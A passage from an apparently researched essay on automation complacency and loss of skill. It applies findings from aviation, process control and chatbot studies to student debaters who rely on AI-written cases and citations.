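Moray and Inagaki also objected on moral grounds. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, a post by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, they write that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the real fault may lie in the system's design. A designer who gives one person a steering task, a fuel task and an automated system to watch makes it inevitable that some failures will be missed.

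The criticism applies most strongly to the 1993 study, because it inferred poor monitoring from missed failures. One reply is to calculate how people should ideally monitor, as *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* did for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. Its model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and implied that people should monitor in the same way however reliable the automation is. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that incurred a higher penalty. This supports the original charge of complacency, although the result depends on the penalties the modellers chose. In the simple formula above, by contrast, greater reliability makes checking less worthwhile.

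Manzey and colleagues analysed each fault in advance, listed the readings a student would need to verify the diagnosis, and compared the list with the student's clicks. Students in the 56-student experiment gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, but kept opening nearly all the essential ones. The researchers describe this part of the decline in checking as students learning to check efficiently.

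But seven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis in that experiment fell short of the standard, which is complacency even by Moray and Inagaki's definition. The other 11 are a problem for both sides of the argument, because they looked at everything an ideal monitor would have looked at and still missed the mistake. Counting looks therefore cannot be the whole test of good monitoring.

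Anyone who defines complacency by what the situation calls for has already accepted Moray and Inagaki's main point. That definition is also harder to apply to debaters. A team that leaves some of its chatbot's citations unopened may be neglecting its job, or it may be using scarce time to check the three its case depends on. To tell which, we would need to know how often the chatbot is wrong, how much a false citation would hurt the team and how long it takes to look one up.

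### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel questioned whether complacency belongs in science at all. In *Human factors and folk models* (Dekker and Hollnagel, 2004), they use it as their main example of a "folk model", an everyday idea that researchers have adopted without turning it into a proper explanation.

The first problem is that "complacency" replaces one label with another. If the only evidence that a pilot was complacent is that the pilot missed a failure, then explaining the miss by complacency is circular. A real explanation would break complacency down into parts that researchers could measure.

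Dekker and Hollnagel also argue that no observation could prove such an account wrong. An investigator can always find complacency after an accident, because a careful pilot would presumably have noticed the problem. They warn that people apply folk models to situations the models weren't meant to cover. They recommend that researchers spend less time inferring states of mind and more time describing how people perform.

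Work on complacency has answered the first charge reasonably well. Manzey and colleagues split the acceptance of wrong advice into incomplete checking, inattentive checking and a deliberate decision to override the evidence, and they measured each separately. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) used a computer simulation made of simple connected units, loosely like nerve cells. The simulation reproduced the basic complacency effect, as well as the effects of automation reliability, task complexity and occasionally returning control to the operator. Reproducing known results is weaker evidence than predicting new ones, but the simulation shows that a specific mechanism can produce the pattern without assuming that the operator was smug or lazy.

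Some claims about complacency have also turned out to be testable. The 1993 study tested whether people neglected reliable automation even when they had nothing else to do, and found that they did not. Manzey and colleagues predicted that more people would follow wrong advice if the aid was more highly automated or if they had used a correct aid for longer. Neither prediction came true. Evidence can therefore count against such claims, provided that researchers decide what to measure before they see who made a mistake.

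The complaint that "complacency" is used too broadly also applies outside the laboratory. Aerossurance reports that in an analysis of accidents and near misses among British railway track workers since 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, assigned to 75% of cases, so the label does little to distinguish one case from another. In one near miss in 2015, a team had walked back from a job while trains were running, without incident, and assumed they could safely do the same after lunch. This looks a lot like learned carelessness, but the team was not monitoring any automation.

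Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) have since widened their criticism in *The ironies of human factors*, tracing the field's troubles to a habit of treating people as components of a work system. Their objection is a useful warning against only comparing an operator's error rate with a gauge's. It does not change the experimental finding that people missed more failures with an aid than without one.

Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety specialist whose 2012 paper Aerossurance discusses, proposed asking instead whether the person saw the risk and, if so, whether they decided to accept it. The word "complacency" covers both cases. A student who has no idea that a chatbot can invent a report has not seen the risk, while the software students who crossed their fingers saw it and carried on. The two would look the same to a judge listening to their speeches, but the second group would learn nothing from being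 told that chatbots make mistakes.

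## Why is it hard to take over from automation, and does this happen to debaters?

An operator can read every gauge, correctly agree that the automation is working, and still not know what to do when it stops. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Unlike poor checking, which causes harm when the automation is wrong, it can cause harm even if the automation has been right all along, because someone who hasn't been doing the work suddenly has to do it.

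Debaters go through a handover like this in every round. A chatbot may have written an accurate case for city-run grocery stores, but the speaker has to answer alone when an opponent asks whether a public store would drive the grocer next door out of business. Most of the middle-schoolers Fitzpatrick judged, who were eleven, could not answer such questions. They may have failed for the same reasons that operators do, or simply because of their age.

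### Bainbridge's process operators

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which deals more with chemical plants and power stations than with cockpits. Bainbridge argued that engineers automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks the engineers could not automate. These usually include stepping in when something goes wrong, which is harder than the routine work the machine took over.

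One of her examples is moving a process to a new level of output. An experienced operator does this smoothly with very few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and overcorrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a veteran who has long been watching automatic controls may perform like a beginner. The veteran will also struggle to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy corrections. Operators mostly take over when something is already wrong with the plant, so they need more skill than usual after a long time without practice.

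Knowledge also fades without use, and Bainbridge illustrates this by asking readers to think of a subject they passed an exam in at school and have not thought about since. She adds that operators develop a working knowledge of a plant only through practice and seeing the results, so classroom teaching alone does not stick. Some people in the industry were already worried that automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

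Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now. According to Bainbridge, they keep a mental picture of the process, made up of predictions and decisions, which is more useful than the raw readings. Operators of manual plants came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. An operator who has to take over immediately must act without it.

Many debaters happen to get about the same amount of time between learning the motion and speaking. Fitzpatrick's league makes students spend that time copying out notes, which is meant to help them understand the material. Bainbridge doubted a similar remedy in control rooms, where managers made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention. She observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

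*Ironies of Automation* argues from other people's studies and industrial practice. It explains why a takeover might go badly but does not measure how badly.

### Experiments on taking over

Manzey and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris as evidence that people cope better if they keep part of the job. Participants worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions in a specialised field, until the system failed and they had to decide for themselves. Endsley and Kiris varied how much control participants had before the failure and measured their situation awareness, or how well they knew what was happening, what it meant and what was likely to happen next.

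Participants with poor situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the automation failed. Those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from active to passive processing, with people following the system's decisions instead of making their own. A delay in deciding would matter a great deal to a debater, because even a good answer is worth little once the questioner has moved on.

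The work by Manzey's group with a simulated space capsule is better evidence that checking and taking over are separate problems. The amount of help students got from the aid made no significant difference to how many accepted a wrong diagnosis. But when the students had to go back to working by hand, only those whose aid had carried out the repairs had trouble. If these were the same problem, the amount of help should have affected both or neither.

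In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two co-authors pooled 18 studies that compared different amounts of automation. The more of a task the automation did, the better people performed while it worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51) and the worse they performed after it stopped (a correlation of −0.34). *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) calls this pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. Nine studies measured performance after the automation stopped, and five of them found the expected harm.

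The harm looked much greater, at −0.90, in studies that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses or carries out an action. Debaters could face this greater harm, because a chatbot that writes a case chooses the arguments as well as collecting the facts. However, only two of the six studies measured how people coped after a breakdown. Both came from Manzey's laboratory, and one was the space-capsule experiment. This is too little evidence to predict much about debating.

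Some results do not fit the pattern. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) had 30 students clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre. The students could not clear every box, so they needed a strategy. The researchers compared ten ways of sharing the work between student and computer, and at random moments returned full control to the student for a minute.

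Students got the most done when they chose the strategy and the computer carried it out. They did worse when the computer helped to come up with strategies, possibly because they then had to consider its suggestions as well as their own. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), the full account of the experiment, gives little support to the idea that more automation always makes takeovers worse. According to the meta-analysis, the experiment's correlation between the amount of automation and performance after a failure was almost exactly zero, and students with more automation tended to have better situation awareness.

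The students in most of these experiments had learned the task only recently. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning tested expert operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator. A computer system helped them through test procedures, doing more of the work in some conditions than in others. More automation did not make the operators worse at handling failures, and by the researchers' measure it improved their situation awareness. Elsewhere, Jamieson and Skraaning write that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies, models of this kind have been little use for predicting how people perform.

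Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve in the plant failed while the computer system helping the operators kept working. They also objected that the researchers had measured whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew what those readings currently were. The experiment had few crews, so it could have missed a real difference. The operators' own ratings suggested that more automation left them further out of the loop. Still, Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far the lumberjack effect applies to real workplaces.

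A debater who has to answer questions without a chatbot has lost the aid, as participants did in the laboratory studies. A debater at a tournament that allows AI during rounds is more like the nuclear operators, who had a new problem but could still use their computer.

### Inattention, passive processing and lost skill

People can end up out of the loop in at least three ways, and each takes a different length of time.

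People monitoring automation can quickly stop paying attention. Bainbridge cites vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people cannot stay focused for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Good automation can make this worse by hiding the early signs of a problem. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 that nearly crashed into the Pacific after one of its engines gradually failed. The autopilot compensated for the failure, so the pilot did not notice it. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

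A person can also follow everything closely and still be passive. Kaber and Endsley define a passive information processor as someone who watches another controller act and agrees or disagrees. Such a person has to understand a decision well enough to accept it, but doesn't have to produce it, compare it with alternatives or work out what comes next. Bainbridge thought that operators following a computer's advice would react more slowly and act less coherently than those who had worked out the steps themselves. She also drew on memory research suggesting that people remember information better the more they have thought about its meaning. An operator might therefore learn very little from a display that takes no thought to read, and the same could be true of a debater reading a chatbot's neat bullet points.

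The slowest way automation makes it hard to take over is by letting a skill fade through months or years of disuse. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) describes a study of this by Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA. His team had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. Testers made instruments such as the altimeter fail, graded the pilots' performance and asked them every two minutes what they were thinking about.

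The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls reasonably well. They had more trouble keeping track in their heads of where they were and where they should be going. They were fairly good at noticing that an instrument had failed, but not at investigating the cause. Casner compares hand-eye skills to riding a bike, which people rarely forget, but thinks reasoning skills need regular practice. His team suspected that pilots keep those reasoning skills better if they stay mentally engaged while the automation flies.

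Simulator flights alone can't show that the pilots used to be better. Casner says airlines don't really teach pilots how to plan an investigation of a fault, so some may never have had the skill they appeared to have lost. The remedy he favours is more practice, which would help in either case.

### The handover at the lectern

Suppose that every claim in a team's AI-written case is true. An opponent's questions could still reveal each of these problems.

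A speaker who cannot say what their own third argument is has not been paying attention, which may be why some of Fitzpatrick's students had to search their paper for answers. This is the easiest failure to prevent, because the speaker only has to read the case properly.

A student who processes a case passively would know it but be unable to go beyond it. They could recite the claim that public grocery stores lower prices, and might have found it convincing, but would not know how to answer if asked whether it holds in a neighbourhood with four supermarkets. A student who had built the argument might already have thought of that objection and narrowed the claim to avoid it. A finished case seldom includes the arguments its author considered and dropped, and a speaker often needs those under questioning.

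Evidence that a debater has lost a skill would have to show them doing worse than before on a motion they had prepared without AI. One bad answer about an AI-written case would not be enough. Coaches could check this by comparing practice debates from the start and end of a season, but nobody appears to have done so.

Debaters also need to follow the debate itself, much as Bainbridge's operators needed to follow what the plant was doing. They have to know which arguments their opponents have answered, which they have ignored and what the judge is likely to care about. A chatbot cannot provide this the night before. The closing speeches that Fitzpatrick believed chatbots had written in advance may have made sense on paper, but they did not fit the debate that took place.

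In some respects, taking over is easier for a debater than for an operator. A presentation by SA Technologies, Endsley's consultancy, divides the out-of-the-loop problem into detecting that a system has failed and understanding the state it is in. Debaters don't have to detect a failure, because they know they must answer questions without a chatbot. Most of the operators in these experiments had to take over without warning, but debaters know weeks ahead and can spend the evening before a tournament answering a teammate's hostile questions.

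But a debater has very little time to recover. Bainbridge thought an operator could safely take over by hand if the plant could be left alone for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. For somewhat faster failures, she suggested well-rehearsed responses to buy time. Debaters do this too, and the platitudes Fitzpatrick heard may have been attempts at it. A stock response can hold a chemical process steady while an operator thinks, but it works badly in debate because the judge is assessing the answer itself, and a stock response doesn't explain why public stores would be cheaper.

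### Understanding work done with AI

Experiments with pilots and operators mostly involve systems that control something or diagnose a fault. Programmers who use AI are closer to debaters, because both end up with a long text they may have to explain.

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, recorded 40 experienced freelance developers as they built web applications with any AI tools they liked. Afterwards, the developers answered ten questions about how their own code met the specifications. To estimate how much thinking each developer had handed over, the researchers counted the steps in the recording and used a simulation to estimate how many steps an average person would have needed without AI. They then calculated

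(*m* − *n*) / *m*

where *m* is the number of steps without AI and *n* the number with it. A developer who took 12 steps over a job that would otherwise have taken 20 would score 0.4.

Developers who handed over more of the work generally understood their code less well, but some who handed over a moderate or large amount understood it very well. Their comments suggest that they used AI to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task. This fits the idea that passive processing does more harm than AI help itself. A debater who asks a chatbot to explain how grocery stores set prices, and then writes the argument, may be better prepared for questions than one who asks the chatbot for the argument.

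The result is a correlation, though, with other possible explanations. The developers chose how to use AI, so those who found the task hardest may have handed over more and understood less. Time pressure could have had the same effect, since half of them had one hour and the other half had four. The scores also depend on an estimate of what an average person would have done. Human judges found more than 85% of a sample of the estimated steps plausible, but some developers must have been faster or slower than average.

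The experiment tests understanding of finished work, and a job of a few hours is too short to show that anyone is losing a skill. The developers also answered questions about their code but did not have to take over and repair it without AI, a task that would have been closer to cross-examination.

One of the software teams at the University of Victoria had to do something like take over from automation when its project failed, and it needed three hours of tutorials to recover. A speaker has only a few seconds, so a similar gap in understanding could lose a debating team the round.

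Researchers still raise more concerns about students' use of AI than they measure. Bernstein, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Benefits*, reviewed 224 papers from 2022 to mid-2025 that discussed harms of generative AI in university computing courses. Harm to students' thinking was the most common concern, and researchers supported it with data more often than other concerns. Most of the papers on it (86.2%) discussed trouble acquiring knowledge, which includes learning false information from a chatbot and learning little because of copying. Other papers discussed declining problem-solving and coding skills. But Bernstein and colleagues judged that many of the harms discussed had too little evidence, and their review left out school students, who make up much of the debating world.

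### Novices and experienced debaters

The sixth graders who could not explain the First Amendment had probably never learned how, rather than lost the skill. They resemble Bainbridge's next generation of operators, who would inherit an automated plant without ever having run one by hand. Aviation research applies less well to these students because the pilots in these studies had trained for years before automation took over part of their work. A chatbot could stop a novice from learning to build an argument, but a novice in 2015 without a chatbot would also have struggled with strict scrutiny.

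Inattention and passive processing can both affect novices. At a tournament, they would be hard to tell apart from lack of knowledge, since all three leave a student unable to explain the argument on the page. Coaches could learn more by asking the student to explain another chatbot-written argument on a familiar subject, such as school uniforms. A student who still couldn't explain it would need to practise working through arguments, while one who could might mostly need to learn some constitutional law.

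Passive processing is the most plausible of the three explanations for an experienced debater. The university competitor whose chatbot wrote her casefile had read all of it and knew how to debate, so inattention and lack of skill don't describe her well. She could still have been slower to defend an argument she had checked than one she had invented. Choosing the questions and looking for mistakes would have made her reading more active, and she might have been able to answer anything.

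Experienced debaters are less likely to lose their skill at rebuttal, because tournaments make them practise it. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run a plant by hand for a short period in every shift, and debating without devices gives speakers similar practice, because they have to listen and reply for themselves. Tournaments don't require the same practice in research and case-building. A student could debate every weekend for two years and answer questions fluently without ever having to find a source or build an argument from nothing. Formats that ban case files and give teams a new motion would reveal weak case-building skills, but even those would not require anyone to look up a source.

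Some people will keep practising without being made to. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much they valued their skill. Rosario's schoolmates who avoided chatbots may have had similar reasons, and a team with a few students like that has someone to turn to when it runs out of prepared answers.

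## Is checking an AI-written argument like monitoring an instrument?

In Skitka's simulated flights, the gauge that could reveal the aid's mistake was on the same screen as the aid, and students knew the gauge was always right. A debater who doubts a chatbot's figure for grocery prices has no such gauge and has to find the report, locate the figure and decide whether it means what the chatbot claimed. People who neglect a gauge they could read in a second might well neglect a source that takes minutes to check. But debaters might also neglect the source for other reasons, such as not knowing how to read it or having better uses for the time.

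### The two tasks compared

| | Student in a simulator | Debater with an AI-written case |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted reference | Gauges on the same screen or a click away | A source the debater has to find, and which may not exist |
| Cost of a check | Seconds | Often minutes for each claim |
| Feedback | Sometimes immediate, like the warning light that stayed red in Manzey's space capsule | After an opponent or judge objects, if anyone does |
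| Right answer | One for each event or fault | One for most facts, none for many judgements |
| Training | Practice on the task and a warning that the aid could fail | Anything from a first tournament to years of debating |
| Price of an error | None in the simulator, possibly lives in a real cockpit | A lost argument, a lost round or an embarrassed speaker |

Most of these differences make checking harder or less rewarding for the debater. But the debater has one big advantage in that a written case doesn't change, while a gauge can enter its red zone when the operator is looking elsewhere. A team with a month to prepare can put everything else aside and check the case line by line.

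The 1993 experiment and the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* suggest that complacency arises only when other tasks compete for attention. If so, that team is unlikely to show it.

### When a check is hard to make

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that people can rely too much on automation even when they have only one task. They searched 890 papers and kept 40, six of them from health care, in which people made errors while using an automated aid. They rated each task for verification complexity, or how hard it is to confirm that the automation is right.

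Automation bias also appeared when people had only one task. These tasks typically involved diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring for one, and verification was complex. Lyell and Coiera concluded that the bias is associated with the mental load of a decision. Either doing several things at once or making a single difficult check can create that load.

Judging a finished debate case is closer to diagnosis than to watching a dial, so this result fits debating better than the 1993 experiment does. But the evidence for it is fairly thin, because few of the 40 studies tested whether people made significantly more errors with the aid than without it, and researchers reported the bias in very different ways.

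Results from health care since then are mixed. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment with software that warns of unsafe prescriptions. Participants missed errors the software had not flagged and acted on incorrect alerts, but they did not do so more often when tasks were more complex or were interrupted. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi measured checking by how long people spent viewing information. People checked prescriptions less when they had the software, and when it was wrong, less checking was associated with more prescribing errors.

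*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 more recent studies with 19,774 participants in all. It reports that an AI's explanations often fail to make people's decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Asking the chatbot to explain an argument, as some of the students in Shenzhen did, may therefore be a poor way to test it.

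Lyell and Coiera included only studies in which people could verify the aid and could have done the task by hand. Those conditions fit an experienced university debater reading a casefile, but not a sixth grader with a page on strict scrutiny.

### What counts as accepting a wrong answer?

An operator's aid makes a recommendation that is either right or wrong, and the operator accepts or rejects it. Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, argue that these conditions don't hold for generative AI. A student writing with a chatbot prompts it, rewrites the reply, asks again and merges the results. The student has no single recommendation to accept or reject, and nothing marks the finished text as correct or incorrect.

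Researchers developed a questionnaire on how students rely on AI and tested it on 382 American undergraduates. Critical evaluation of the output and dependent reliance, which means handing over the thinking as well as the writing, emerged as separate traits rather than opposite ends of one scale, so a student could score high on both. The competitor who had a chatbot write her whole casefile and then read all of it for mistakes may be an example.

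Their argument applies to only part of a debating case. In the invented example of the Kansas grocery store, a researcher could check whether the 2019 report exists and gives a figure of 12%, then mark a team's acceptance of those claims as right or wrong, just as Skitka marked button presses. Whether the result would hold in New York is a matter of judgement, though some answers are clearly worse than others, and whether this is the best argument to use has no correct answer.

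For that last choice, researchers could ask whether the team considered any arguments the chatbot hadn't offered. Counting the wrong answers the team accepted makes little sense there.

Continually rewriting an argument can also make debaters feel they have checked it when they haven't. A debater might change every word around the 12% figure and feel that the argument is now their own without ever looking the number up.

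### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

The closest experimental evidence on chatbots comes from Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They studied "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out.

Shaw and Nave gave participants seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Some participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, on the same page, though they didn't have to open it or follow its answers. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short justification either way.

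These are the percentages of puzzles that participants solved in the three experiments.

| | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds a puzzle | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| Experiment 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Experiment 3, pay and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

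In the second experiment, the two chatbot columns include only people who opened the chatbot at least twice, so the gap between the columns looks wider than in the other experiments.

The first experiment had 359 participants, of whom 238 could use the chatbot. They opened it for slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. People with access to the chatbot were more confident in their answers than people without it (77.0% against 65.3%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

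The 79.8% figure exaggerates the harm, because many people would have made the chatbot's mistakes by themselves. Participants without it got more than half the puzzles wrong. A better measure is the fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, or about 14 percentage points. People opened the chatbot only about half the time, so the fall when they did was probably nearer 27 points, assuming that its presence on the page made no difference when they left it unopened.

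In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle. Their accuracy fell with or without the chatbot. They did not consult it more often than participants without a time limit (49.9% of puzzles against 53.9%), and they followed its wrong advice about as often (72.3% against 74.6%). But when they opened the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they solved the puzzle only 6.2% of the time, compared with 19.7% across all three experiments. Many who resisted the wrong advice still failed to find the right answer, so rejecting a chatbot's answer is of limited use to someone without time to work out the right one.

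In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants could earn 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, but still accepted most of it. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become more discerning and not just more suspicious.

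Shaw and Nave introduced the pay and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. Debaters already have a strong incentive because they want to win, but nobody tells them after each claim whether it was true. If the improvement came mainly from feedback, the desire to win would not make up for the lack of it.

These results are not a clear case of automation complacency. The chatbot was wrong half the time, so participants had no run of correct answers to make them complacent, and seven puzzles were too few to form a habit. They may have already formed one by using ChatGPT elsewhere, and those who trusted AI more did follow wrong advice more often. Still, the experiments suggest that a student could accept a chatbot's argument unchecked at their first tournament.

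Solving the puzzles was more like checking an argument's reasoning than checking its sources, because everything participants needed was on the screen. Each puzzle had one right answer. Shaw, interviewed in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), called the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of everyday AI use.

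Shaw and Nave also stress that surrender is not inherently irrational, and their results support this. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, averaged over right and wrong advice, against 45.8% for those without it. The chatbot would have had to be wrong almost two-thirds of the time before people did better without it, assuming their behaviour stayed the same. With pay and feedback, this benefit vanished (63.3% with the chatbot and 64.2% without), presumably because people trying hard needed less help.

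### Some debaters may be unable to judge the output

A debater who can't tell a good argument from a bad one has no habit of checking for complacency to weaken.

Even a well-educated reader can be in this position. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to summarise a 2018 paper on poetry workshops about environmental change. The summary included the claim that poetry improves memory by 27%. The paper didn't examine memory and contained no such figure, but Illingworth noticed only because he had written the paper. A debater could reason carefully about that summary and still miss the mistake.

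However, the debater could open the paper. A person who can't judge a claim by reading it may still be able to check it against a source, and knowing little about a subject is a good reason to do so. Inability is a more convincing explanation for not checking when the reader couldn't understand the source, as most eleven-year-olds couldn't understand a Supreme Court judgment.

Experts also accept wrong output. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians deferred to a language model's diagnoses even when it was wrong. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on chatbots in treating infectious diseases, cites another study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study of ophthalmology cases,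 in which clinicians became more confident after using conversational AI, even when it had led them to change a right answer to a wrong one.

Even AI researchers, who should know better and are able to look up a reference, have published invented ones. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 invented references in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Two-thirds of the 100 were complete fabrications.

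Being unable to check AI output therefore can't be the only reason people accept it unchecked. It could still be the main reason among beginners, because we can infer little about children from evidence about physicians.

People's attitudes may matter as well as their ability. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), 295 people judged whether faces were real or AI-generated, with guidance that was right only half the time. Among those who believed the guidance came from AI, people with a more positive view of AI were worse at telling the faces apart. Trust in humans made no difference among those who believed the guidance came from humans. The researchers did not manipulate attitudes, so some other trait could explain the link.

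A coach could tell inability from complacency by showing the student the relevant passage in the source and asking whether it supports the claim. A student who can't tell lacks the skill. A student who sees the problem at once but never opened the source must have had another reason for not checking. Timing would also help, because inability should be obvious the first time a student uses a chatbot, whereas complacency should grow as the chatbot keeps being right.

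### Some debaters may care more about winning than about accuracy

A debater wants the judge to believe an argument, even one for a side the debater rejects, whereas an operator monitoring a gauge wants the reading to be accurate. Some debaters may use a doubtful statistic without checking it because it sounds good and they would rather not know whether it is true.

A large experiment suggests that this could help. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Online participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions, discussed it by text with a debater or an AI, then rated it again. The debaters had voted for the positions they thought they could argue best and had done about eight hours of paid research. They moved opinion 8.3 percentage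 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI moved it a further 4.6 points.

The AI's main advantage was volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours practising with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They made about 50% more claims per conversation, but did not become significantly more persuasive. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed. It then did as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

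The limits cut the number of fact-checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for only 75%. Participants could hardly tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

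A debater trying to win over such an audience would gain more from adding claims than from checking them, and a chatbot can supply endless claims. But these were private chats with no opponent. In a debate, the other team looks for false claims, and the judge has usually heard many cases before. The results on accuracy are also correlations, because the researchers didn't vary accuracy on its own. The results don't show how carefully debaters treat AI text either, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI text out of the debaters' messages.

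A coach could distinguish this motive from complacency by telling a team, shortly before a practice debate, that one of its statistics is false and that its opponents cannot find out. A team that had merely failed to check would drop the statistic, while one that puts persuasion first would be tempted to keep it.

### Some debaters may be saving time sensibly

A team may also know that its chatbot makes mistakes, be able to find them, care about them, and still have good reason not to look. Moray and Inagaki made this point about operators. The simple formula for operators assumed that a check always reveals the error, but a debater's check often doesn't. Allowing for this, a check is worth making when

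*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *d* is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, and *p*, *L* and *c* again stand for the chance of an error, the loss it would cause and the cost of checking.

Suppose a chatbot's claims are wrong 5% of the time and a check finds 80% of errors. Then *p* × *d* is 0.04, and checking is worthwhile only if the loss is more than 25 times the cost. If the chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, *p* × *d* is 0.16, and checking is worthwhile if the loss is more than 6.25 times the cost.

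#### How often are AI citations wrong?

Both error rates are realistic for citations, though the true rate depends heavily on the model and on what counts as an error.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested 168,021 web addresses that three models with web search had cited in answers to expert questions. The share that failed to open was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By subject, the share was lowest for business questions (5.4%) and highest for theology (11.4%). In a separate test of ten models and research agents, between 3% and 13% of the addresses had probably never existed.

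Studies of academic references found much higher rates. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the share of fabricated references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found rates of invalid references from 14% to 95%. It also found that letting models search online did not consistently help.

A citation can also lead to a real source that doesn't support the claim. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a model small enough to run on a personal device, and about 42% of its cited claims lacked support in the source. Larger models may do much better, but it is hard to say by how much. Researchers usually have software judge whether a source supports a claim, and *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) points out that different judging systems disagree, so their results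 can't be compared directly.

None of these tests covers the strongest chatbots of late 2026, which may make fewer mistakes. But in August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several chatbots repeated misinformation when asked about false claims circulating online.

#### What a sensible team would check

Illingworth asks for the original source of anything he plans to repeat, which he says takes about two minutes. A two-minute check on the 5% chatbot is worthwhile if an error would set the team back by more than 50 minutes' worth of work. For the 20% chatbot, the threshold is 12.5 minutes.

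The loss depends on whether anyone notices. If a team would give up three hours of work to avoid being caught with an invented statistic, but thinks opponents would catch only one in ten, its expected loss from each one is 18 minutes. It should check the less reliable chatbot's statistics but not the more reliable one's. It should also check the figure its whole case depends on before one that only adds detail.

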